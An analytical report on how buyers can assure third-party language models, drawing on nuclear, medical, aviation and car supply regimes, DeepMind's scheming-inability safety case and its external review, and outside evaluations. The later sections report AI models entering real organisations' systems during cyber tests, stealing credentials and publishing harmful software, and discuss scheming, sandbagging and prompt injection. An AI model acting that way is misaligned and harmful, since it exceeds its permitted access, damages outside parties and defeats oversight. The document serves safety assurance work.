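British regulators put more emphasis on the buyer's competence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires the company that holds a site licence to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as an organisation that knows when it needs outside work and can specify that work, set standards for it, supervise it and judge the result. The licensee stays responsible for safety whatever it contracts out.

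The staff who do this must belong to the licensee's core safety capability, the knowledge and resources it keeps within its own organisation. ONR accepts contractors among them if they work inside the organisation under its training and procedures. It expects the licensee to justify the balance between employees and contractors, name the posts responsible, and use audits to check that the arrangement works.

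ONR writes that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, and to problems in building the reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland.

A hospital could meet much of this standard. It needs someone who can specify a miss rate for urgent messages, notice that a provider's test used a different definition of "urgent", and refuse a model that fails. None of this requires access to the weights. But a nuclear licensee must also understand its plant's design, and ONR expects it to plan how to obtain expert design knowledge from the vendor. A model provider has less of this knowledge to share, because it cannot predict the model's answers from the weights. An intelligent customer for AI therefore needs to know the limits of the supplier's understanding, even if a contract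 or a confident salesperson obscures them.

### Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

Medical device makers have long built products on software they did not write, such as operating systems and databases. The international standard IEC 62304 calls this software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. A hospital that only uses a device does not have to apply the standard, but a company that sold the message-sorting system as a medical device would have to apply it to the language model inside.

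The standard sorts software into three classes. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk, class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C software could contribute to death or serious injury. For every class, the manufacturer records the SOUP's name, its maker and a unique designation such as a version number. For classes B and C, the manufacturer also specifies what the SOUP must do and which hardware and software it needs to run. If the SOUP could contribute to a hazard, the manufacturer must read any list of known faults that the supplier publishes for that version and decide whether any of them could cause harm. The manufacturer also needs a procedure for handling updates and software that the supplier stops supporting.

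The standard does not require the supplier's development records, so a device maker can put a language model through the process while knowing little about how it was developed. The fault list is harder to adapt, because a model provider can report that its model sometimes gives wrong medical advice, but not exactly when. A database maker, by contrast, can report that version 4.2 loses a record when two users save at once, and a device maker can design around that fault. A useful fault list for a model would give the failure rate for each type of input and the model version the provider tested.

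The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued guidance on off-the-shelf software in medical devices in 1999 and revised it in 2023. The guidance covers generally available software for which the device maker cannot claim complete control of the life cycle. The maker has to explain to the FDA what the software is, why it is appropriate, how the maker tested it, and how it will keep the wrong version out of the device. For devices whose failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA also asks for assurance about the supplier's development methods and a plan to maintain the device if the supplier withdraws support. It recommends auditing the supplier. If an audit is impossible and the remaining risk is still serious, the FDA warns that the software may not be appropriate for the device.

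A remotely served model is hard to accept as a bought-in part because the device maker cannot keep out the wrong version if the provider chooses which one runs, and most buyers cannot audit a large AI developer. A maker that runs downloaded weights can at least control the version.

The FDA took up this problem in November 2024, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting to discuss medical devices that use generative AI. The agency noted in its briefing paper that a device maker who builds on another company's foundation model, a general-purpose model that others adapt, may lack information about its training data and may not control later changes to it. Much of the committee's discussion was about monitoring devices after they reach patients. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, asking applicants who used a pre-trained model to say how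 they obtained it and which data set its developer trained it on. For many leading language models, an applicant could not describe the training data in any detail. The committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental-health devices.

The FDA has not ruled out devices that contain a third-party model. The device maker must show that the whole device is safe and effective for its intended use, even if it lacks information about the model. A narrow device with a fixed model and thorough clinical testing might meet that requirement. The case is much weaker for a device whose behaviour may change whenever the model's provider updates its service.

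### Service history in aircraft

Aviation authorities accept software through DO-178C, a 2011 standard that grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives. A company reusing existing software, including off-the-shelf software, has to meet the objectives for the level at which the aircraft will use it. If the supplier's records have gaps, the company fills them, for example by reconstructing missing requirements or running further tests.

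A language model would fail at the standard's higher levels. The standard calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and to account for any code that isn't tied to a requirement. A developer can trace a requirement to the program that runs the model, but not to particular weights among the model's billions.

DO-178C also allows service history as an alternative source of evidence. The applicant proposes how much history is enough and agrees this with the authority. It must show that:

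- the software was under configuration control, so that everyone knows which version was in service;
- the earlier operating environment was relevant to the new one;
- users reported problems reliably, and someone analysed the reports;
- changes made during the period do not invalidate the history.

A popular language model's service history includes far more hours of use than any flight computer's, but most of that use has little to do with sorting patients' messages, and the provider may have changed the model several times during it. The reporting condition is the hardest to meet. A pilot usually notices when a display goes blank and has to report it, but someone who receives a plausible wrong answer may never notice, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the model is free of errors. At the hospital, the provider would learn that a message had gone to the wrong queue only if a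 clinician found it and told the company.

European and American authorities are developing separate rules for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, and it covers the reuse of trained models. An applicant has to assess the effect of reusing a model, including whether its original operating conditions match the new ones. For a commercial model, the applicant also has to analyse its functions and prepare to deactivate those the aircraft does not need. This is reasonable for a network that recognises runways and perhaps taxiways. But a language model that sorts messages can also write poems and computer code, and nobody knows how to list all its functions, let alone switch off the unwanted ones. Filters around the model would restrict its output without removing the functions.

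In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07. The US Federal Aviation Administration's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in operation, and proposes starting with simpler, lower-risk uses. A joint committee of the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, which also starts with models that developers train and freeze before use. This work suits a bought-in model with frozen weights and good development records, but not a general-purpose model that its provider updates remotely.

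### Proven in use in cars

Car makers follow ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. They can reuse software by, among other ways, qualifying it as a component. The company specifies what the software has to do, how it responds to errors and overload, and its known faults. It then tests the unchanged software against that specification, including under abnormal conditions, and confirms that the results apply to the intended use. Unlike the safety element out of context described earlier, the component need not come from a supplier who had automotive safety in mind.

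The hospital could write much of such a specification for its model, though the "unchanged" requirement would again exclude most remote services. Abnormal conditions would be harder to specify. For a software library, these might be a missing input or a number out of range, but for a language model they include any unusual message a patient might type.

ISO 26262 also permits a "proven in use" argument for a part with a long record in the field. For an ASIL D requirement, the company has to show, with 70% confidence, that potentially dangerous incidents occur at a rate below one in a billion hours. If no such incident has occurred, this takes 1.2 billion hours of use, equivalent to four million cars each driven for 300 hours in a year. The company also needs a reliable system for recording incidents, and has to analyse every change to the part or its environment.

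A widely used model might accumulate that many hours quickly, but hours are the wrong unit because the hospital's limit concerns urgent messages. An hour of answering recipe questions adds no relevant evidence. The record would need to consist of messages like the hospital's, sorted by the same version of the model, with a clinician checking each result. Almost nobody collects such a record across customers, although a group of hospitals using the same frozen model could.

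*ISO/PAS 8800*, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's approach to AI. It fills a gap in ISO 26262, which was designed mainly for hardware faults and conventional software errors. It requires developers to derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, to manage data sets as carefully as other safety-related work, and to build an assurance argument that explains why the evidence is sufficient. It also covers monitoring in operation and confidence in the tools used to train models. A car maker that buys a model still needs its supplier's cooperation, because much of the new work concerns training data that only the supplier has seen. If the supplier keeps that data secret, the car maker's assurance argument will lack evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 expects.

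### Creusot Forge

The records of Creusot Forge in France show how far all these regimes depend on honest suppliers. The forge, which the nuclear company Areva bought in 2006, made large steel parts for French and foreign reactors. Each part came with a manufacturing file that recorded its chemistry, heat treatment and test results.

The first warning came in late 2014, when Areva physically tested steel from a forged head similar to the one on the new reactor vessel at Flamanville. In a standard impact test, the steel absorbed an average of 52 joules, below the required 60. It contained too much carbon in places, which makes steel less resistant to cracking. The French regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), made the anomaly public in April 2015. Areva had auditors review the forge's work, but ASN judged the first results inadequate and asked for a deeper review, which found irregular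 manufacturing files.

In May 2016, ASN announced that Areva had identified inconsistencies, alterations or omissions in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965. Areva believed that about 50 of them were in service in French reactors. Some workers had marked the suspect files with two bars, so the forge's own records had contained signs of the irregularities for decades. Neither the customers' inspections nor the regulator's had exposed the irregularities.

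Fessenheim 2 had the longest shutdown. The forge had not cut enough metal from the end of an ingot when it made a shell for one of the reactor's steam generators, and this was missing from the file given to the regulator, ASN. ASN suspended the generator's test certificate in July 2016, when the reactor was already offline. EDF, the operator, had to show by tests and calculations that the steel was strong enough even though the forge had not followed the approved process. The reactor did not restart until April 2018. At Gravelines 5, an irregularity in the file of a new steam generator disrupted EDF's plan to install it.

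That autumn ASN also ordered EDF to shut down five other reactors early to inspect their steam generators, because the reactors had parts from a Japanese forge whose steel might contain too much carbon. ASN was not alleging that anyone had falsified records for those parts. For the Creusot parts, ASN gave EDF until the end of 2018 to review the manufacturing files of every operating reactor that contained them.

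The Creusot Forge case supports the NRC's refusal to accept certificates alone. It also counts against relying too heavily on surveys, since inspectors visited the forge for years. The problems were exposed by a test of the steel itself, followed by a comparison of the forge's internal records with what it had told its customers. An operator buying a model should ask for both kinds of check. It can rerun the provider's tests on its own copy of the model, or have an outside body do so, and it can ask for the raw results behind the summary in a system card. There is no evidence that AI providers falsify their safety results as the forge did. But a provider can leave an unfavourable test out of a summary far more easily than a forge can hide weak steel, and a buyer who sees only the summary would not know.

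When EDF re-examined a part, it still had the part and could keep the reactor shut in the meantime. A hospital may have neither the model nor the records if its AI provider has retired the tested version. A hospital should therefore obtain the raw test results and a right to continued access to that version before relying on the model.

### Which requirements transfer

The table applies the four industries' requirements to model providers and their customers.

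| Requirement | Where it comes from | Does it transfer? | What it means for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the safety function and the critical characteristics | Nuclear | Yes | The operator can do this alone, from its own limits on harm. |
| Keep staff who can specify, test and refuse a product | Nuclear (Britain) | Yes | The staff also need to know what the provider cannot explain. |
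| Test the part for its intended use | All four | Yes | The operator samples realistic inputs, not copies of the product. |
| Record the exact version and keep others out | Medical devices, aircraft | Downloaded: yes. Remote: needs changing | A remote provider has to keep the tested version available and give operators a way to confirm it. |
| Review the supplier's known faults | Medical devices, cars | Needs changing | The provider reports failure rates by type of input and by version. |
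| Survey the supplier's controls | Nuclear, medical devices | Needs changing | Groups of operators share a survey that covers the characteristics they need. |
| Watch the work at the source | Nuclear | Needs changing | Inspectors watch the provider's tests, since watching training reveals few defects. |
| Evaluate and report defects after the sale | Nuclear | Needs changing | The provider reports defects in the model, and the operator judges their effect on its own use. |
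| Obtain development records and training-data details | Medical devices, aircraft, cars | Fails with most current providers | Providers could disclose more, but traces from requirements to weights do not exist. |
| Rely on service history or proven use | All but medical devices | Fails for general use | A record counts only for one frozen version, on similar inputs, with someone checking for errors. |
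| Identify and deactivate unused functions | Aircraft | Fails | Nobody can list a general-purpose model's functions, and filters only restrict its output. |

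## Can what AI developers publish serve as a safety case for a component?

Few buyers can audit a model provider, so most rely on what it publishes, usually a system card. In 2025 Google DeepMind published something closer to a safety case, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. A research team later tried to reuse that argument for a fictional robot maker, as a real customer might, but could not.

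### DeepMind's inability argument

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind wrote the argument. It concerns a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developer intended, and it has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, such a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using those facts, and looking for more.
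- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The premises are that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and that the two are not both present. It follows that there is no severe harm. The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the premises.

DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth, including one of whether the model can cover its tracks, and eleven of situational awareness. The first premise relies mainly on an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

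### What the external review found missing

Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which they published in April 2026. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked from its public documents, so some of what they found missing may exist inside the company. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

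The reviewers' main complaint was that DeepMind described the system and its use vaguely. "Internal deployment", for instance, could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They therefore wrote their own description, with eleven components. These include the people who set tasks and review results, the software that assembles each prompt, the memory, the gateway to other programs and the safety monitors. In their reading, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model.

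A product's other components can supply abilities that the model lacks on its own. A model can learn where it is running from notes stored in earlier sessions. Software can link many harmless-looking steps to achieve something that a monitor would not detect from any single step. A model could therefore show no stealth or situational awareness in any test done on it alone and still have some of both as part of a finished product.

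DeepMind also did not define "severe harm". In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and written that the exact line "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide". The reviewers answered that DeepMind still had to say what scale of harm its argument covered. They are right, since a developer can state the limits of its own claim without deciding what society should accept. To proceed, the reviewers assumed a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

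The reviewers cited two accidents against the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. In both cases, a change passed ordinary checks and did great damage although nobody had hidden anything, so a scheming model might not need much stealth either. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example.

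The evidence for the second premise was thin for the number of tests, because nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, which is whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably show the tested behaviour, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the ability in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

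The validity period was also loosely defined. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. DeepMind was presumably also trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers want those abilities. This work could make the second premise false.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and releasing its tests, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field. A developer that publishes only test scores avoids this kind of criticism because it gives reviewers no argument to check.

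### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues then tried to use DeepMind's argument as a component safety case. A team of four worked for 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the developer of the method they were testing. The method is meant to show whether the person who approves a system understands the safety argument for it. Team members played the expert who writes the argument and the manager who has to rely on it.

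The fictional company RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. The company counts any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable harm, measured over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. It wants three months' use of the agent to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm.

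The team divided this allowance among the possible causes. Human malice received 1 in 20,000, while the agent's mistakes and its scheming received 1 in 40,000 each:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

They detailed only how scheming could lead to harm through product code, and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. They conceded that they had not derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

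DeepMind's argument did not fit RobotCorp's case, most obviously because it covered only use inside Google. It also addressed harm on a much larger scale. If the agent hid a flaw that led to a $50 million recall, the loss would be five times RobotCorp's limit, but a claim that the model cannot cause $1 billion of harm would still be true. The $1 billion figure is the reviewers' assumption, but any harm large enough to count as harm to humanity would be far above a robot maker's limit. DeepMind also gave no probability, so RobotCorp had nothing to compare with its allowance of 1 in 40,000.

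The third obstacle was the list of unresolved defeaters. DeepMind had identified some and the April reviewers had added others. The RobotCorp team found important ones it could not resolve. This is the least independent part of the result, because Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the April review. By contrast, anyone can confirm the mismatch in setting by reading DeepMind's claim.

Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind mislabelled its argument as an inability argument. An inability argument should hold wherever the model runs, but DeepMind's first premise assumes competent oversight. If O stands for that oversight, the premise is (H ∧ O) ⇒ (T ∧ W). Combined with not (T ∧ W), this gives O ⇒ not H, meaning that severe harm will not happen while the oversight works. Engineers call this a control argument. A customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight, so they can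 use the conclusion only if they can show that their own oversight is as good. DeepMind had not described its oversight in enough detail for anyone to compare the two.

As difficulties accumulated, the team asked RobotCorp's managers to approve less. It first proposed general use of Gemini 2.5 throughout the company, then narrowed this to a coding agent for product developers and added safeguards around the agent and in the robots. Finally, it asked only whether RobotCorp should spend more on developing those safeguards and gathering evidence for a later decision. RobotCorp could reverse the decision to spend more, and nobody would be hurt if it was wrong. DeepMind's argument contributed almost nothing to the new safety case. The team kept it for extra confidence, but planned to delete it because they had called it flawed elsewhere in the same document.

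The trial also exposed the problem that a coding agent, unlike a bought-in valve, may write some of the tests and descriptions that reviewers later use as evidence about its code. The team decided not to count anything the agent wrote as evidence until someone had confirmed it independently.

The trial cannot show that RobotCorp's replacement safety case would have worked. The company is invented, the team gathered no real evidence on the new safeguards, and the safety case was too immature for a confidence analysis. The team also did not weigh the cost of the safeguards against the expected gain in productivity, or try out the tests it designed of the managers' understanding. One team member who played a manager wrote that the argument's apparent completeness was a reason to be wary.

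The negative result is firmer because it depends on what DeepMind claimed, not on details of RobotCorp. But it concerns only one argument, which DeepMind did not write for customers, so it does not show that a developer couldn't write a usable one.

Newer models may make the task harder. In November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says has worked for days on bugs across large codebases (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*). Barrett and colleagues doubt that inability arguments will remain possible for the most capable models, citing the stealth of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in. A convincing argument that a model is aligned would serve customers just as well, but Barrett and colleagues know of none.

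### What a provider would have to ship

Barrett and colleagues recommend that providers supply a safety justification with each model, as suppliers in the car, rail and industrial control industries do with their components. The justification would begin with the conditions of use for each safety claim. DeepMind would have had to describe the oversight its argument assumed precisely enough for RobotCorp to check whether it had the equivalent.

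The provider would also supply a failure analysis at the model's boundary, where inputs enter and outputs leave. It would describe the known ways the model goes wrong or an attacker can misuse it, how a scheming model might act, and how reliable the model is. RobotCorp's team had to work out these risks alone, and at first missed that an agent might influence staff or help an outsider to obtain data. They noticed this only when they compared their safety case with British government guidance on disloyal employees. A provider sees how its model fails for many customers, so it should be able to list more risks.

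The remaining item is data on the model's capabilities that customers can use to design safeguards. A customer that does not trust a model has to decide how capable an opponent its safeguards must withstand. RobotCorp's team assumed an agent that codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer. It then had to use an unknown, E, for the share of sabotage attempts that its checks should catch. Measurements from the provider, such as how often the model got a deliberate flaw past a reviewer, could replace some of this guesswork. They would also be more useful than a claim about $1 billion of harm, because each customer could apply its own limit.

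These figures are valid only for a specified configuration, which RobotCorp's team defined as the model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changed, the agent could still propose code but could not add it to the product until the company had repeated its checks. The April reviewers also wanted developers to publish the prompts, tools and pass marks behind each test, and to say which changes or new evidence would invalidate the safety case.

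### A system card compared with the list

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, suits the hospital example because it has a section on health, though it is no longer OpenAI's latest. It reports tests on forbidden content, on images, and on mental-health conversations with simulated hostile users. It also covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). The health section includes HealthBench, which grades a model's replies in health conversations against criteria written by doctors.

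The table sets the card and the documents around it against the proposed contents, from the hospital's position.

| Proposed item | What the card and related documents offer | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | None of the card's first five sections has conditions of use as its subject. Usage policies list what customers may not do. | The languages, instructions and types of message for which a result holds. |
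| Failure analysis at the boundary | Tests of difficult prompts, jailbreaks and prompt injection. | The share of urgent messages missed, by type, and how often a hidden instruction changes the queue. |
| Capability data for designing safeguards | HealthBench results and other safety scores. | Results on sorting messages, with the kinds of errors that a second check has to catch. |
| Identified configuration | The model's name. | The exact version, instructions, settings and safeguards behind each result. |

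The card comes closest to supplying the failure analysis that a safety case needs. A patient could paste in text that contains an instruction to mark the message as routine, and a prompt injection test is directly relevant to that danger. The hospital would still have to repeat the test with its own instructions to the model, because a defence that works in one product may fail in another.

The HealthBench score is easier to misuse. It is no substitute for a miss rate, because a model can give excellent advice about chest pain when someone asks for it and still put a vague message about chest pain in the wrong queue.

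Usage policies are a poor substitute for conditions of use. A policy may forbid a customer from using a model to diagnose patients without a doctor, for example, but an engineer needs to know whether the provider's miss rate still holds when the messages are in Spanish. A customer could obey every rule in the policy and still be outside the tested conditions.

A name does not fully identify a configuration either, because the same model can have different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives that model a short identifier, but also describes cybersecurity safeguards that were part of OpenAI's approach to the release. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the trade website TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A test of how often Fable refuses dangerous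 requests would therefore be little evidence of how often Mythos does. The separate names help customers tell these two configurations apart, but customers also need to know which safeguards were active in each test.

Providers can already meet part of this requirement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final rounds of biological safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released.

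Some cards are much fuller than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, the model's safety as an agent and its alignment. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. He would like every developer to run every test that any developer runs, which would help buyers compare suppliers. But a longer list of tests would not be enough for a customer to know when the results apply.

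Developers also publish safety frameworks, which could in principle supply the missing harm thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which RobotCorp could not compare with its $10 million limit.

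The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The benchmark also follows a proposal led by one of the paper's authors. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found the new versions fuller, but they still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

Companies may hold much of what a customer needs without publishing it. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) reviews eight release documents and related frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that such documents now serve as the public account of a model even when the evidence that matters most to the decision stays inside the company. The hospital cannot use evidence that stays inside the company to fill a gap in its safety case.

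### How providers might answer

A general-purpose model has more uses than its provider could analyse, so the provider can reasonably decline to give customers one figure for the chance that the model causes harm. The same error may spoil a recipe in one product and injure a worker in another. But this does not justify leaving out the conditions of tests the provider has already run, because it can publish the instructions, tools and settings it used without knowing who its customers are. It could also write fuller justifications for a few common uses, such as coding. The hospital itself would probably still have to measure the miss rate for messages about infants, since few other customers need that figure.

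Security and trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A detailed failure analysis could help attackers, and a published test may end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil it as a test. The April reviewers accept that developers may need to withhold the layout of their internal systems, the workings of sensitive monitors and some test materials. They want the developer to say that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

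That arrangement protects the secrets but gives the hospital a reviewer's conclusion instead of evidence it can check. Anthropic already verifies organisations before it sells them Mythos 5.2, and a provider could use a similar process to share failure analyses in confidence with some customers. Secrecy also doesn't justify withholding basic conditions of use, because an attacker gains little from learning that a provider tested its model only in English.

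Providers can also say that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the model. Barrett and colleagues agree, and so does *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which adds that thresholds for capability or safety scores often depend on context. It is therefore unreasonable to demand a certificate that a model is simply "safe". For the same reason, RobotCorp must show for itself that its robots stop before they hit someone, whatever the provider supplies.

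But if a model's safety depends on its surroundings, customers need to know which surroundings the provider assumed. Although RobotCorp can describe its own factory better than Google can, it has no way to find out what oversight Google relied on in judging the model safe to use.

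## How much weight can an outside test or audit bear?

An outside evaluator can sometimes examine a model provider's internal work when customers such as RobotCorp and the hospital cannot. If Apollo or METR has spent months working inside a developer, a customer would like to cite the evaluator's report without investigating further. In the summer of 2026, customers gained a reason to read such reports more carefully. A contractor that four large developers had hired to test their models had unknowingly left test machines connected to the internet.

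### What outside evaluators are for

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three purposes of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. For confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, review how it designed them, or examine the reasoning from the results to a decision. For robustness, they test the same safety claim with methods they choose themselves, which can include attacks on the model's safeguards. For supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

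The provider claims that its model misses at most 1 in 200 urgent messages. An evaluator who reruns the provider's test and gets the same rate has confirmed the result. If she tests the model on new messages written by nurses and the rate holds, she has shown that it is robust. But if she only helped the provider write the original test, the hospital has only one piece of evidence and should not cite her involvement as a second opinion.

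The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits. To rerun a test, an evaluator needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which developers often find hard to supply. Even with all of these, the results may differ, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A review of a test's design cannot catch mistakes made while running it. A review of the safety argument relies on documents that describe how the safeguards should work, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

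The Forum also writes that developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths they consider most useful. This is how the companies under assessment describe their own current practice, which leaves the choice of what outsiders examine largely with the developer.

### What the safety case should record

Suppose the provider publishes an outside report in which the model missed 4 of 1,000 urgent messages, slightly better than the promised 1 in 200. The hospital should record seven things about the evaluation in its safety case before using that figure. The answers below are invented but not unusual.

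| What to record | What the hospital finds | What follows for its safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The April version | If the provider has changed the model since, the figure describes a different product. |
| Safeguards on or off | Off | The figure describes the bare model. The hospital's version has filters, which may block some messages. |
| Access given | Remote questions only | The evaluator could count misses but knows little about how the provider trained or monitored the model. |
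| Time allowed | Two working days | Rare failures, and failures that appear only in long sessions, may not have come up. |
| Who paid | The provider, which also chose the evaluator | The hospital should ask whether the provider commissioned other tests and did not publish them. |
| Who could edit the report | The provider could remove confidential passages | The hospital needs to know whether it did, and whether the evaluator thinks this matters. |
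| What the evaluator did not test | Messages about infants or in Spanish | The figure supports no claim about either. |

Evaluators are often right to turn safeguards off, because a developer that wants to know how much damage its model could do has to test it without the filters that would prevent that damage. But the results are then weak evidence about the product that customers buy. Testing without safeguards is also more dangerous, and that danger materialised in 2026.

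### The Irregular case

Irregular is an Israeli company that AI developers hire to test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical test, a model tries to break into the simulated network of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its post-mortem of 14 August 2026, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before each release, usually within 48 to 72 hours.

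On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests and began to search the records of past ones. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic's model Claude could have reached the internet in 141,006 runs. In six of them, it reports, Claude entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs made up three incidents affecting three organisations.

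The machines were online, but Anthropic had told Claude that everything around it was a simulation without internet access. Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then identified the target as real and stopped. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

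In an alignment assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident to the July figures, bringing the total to seven runs. In this incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. Anthropic had used AI agents for its first search and had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

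Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with stronger signs that the targets were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

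A safety case that cited the July post would therefore have been wrong within six weeks about both the number of incidents and their cause. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within bounds. That gap belongs in the last row of the table, but nobody could have entered it before the incidents because nobody had thought of it.

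### The assumption that nobody owned

Anthropic ran its models without the usual safeguards, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. In safety-contract terms, containment was an assumption of use, and Anthropic relied on Irregular, which had built the environment, to make it true. Anthropic wrote the assumption into Claude's instructions, but neither company checked it or knew that it was false.

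Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular writes that it unintentionally made internet access available, but also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. If some tests need a connection and others must not have one, somebody has to decide whether each test should have access and then confirm that it is set up that way. Apparently, the two companies had not assigned anyone to do this. Irregular now plans to document each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers.

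In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access, as OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August. Some agents went beyond the permitted systems. The institute counted 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had not told the agents clearly how they could use the internet, so the test was not a model of good practice. But the institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour, whereas the incidents in Irregular's environments went unnoticed for months.

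Someone who had tried to open an outside website from a test machine would have found the open connection before any model started work. Reading more transcripts would have been a poor way to find it. Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and Anthropic's original count works out at one run in 23,501. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts from those runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing even one of the six incidents. Monitoring software also has trouble, because nearly everything in a cyber test looks like an attack.

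The operator's record of an outside evaluation should therefore have an eighth entry, naming who confirmed that the test environment matched its description, and how. Anthropic and OpenAI are both taking on work that each had left to its contractor. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with testers and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

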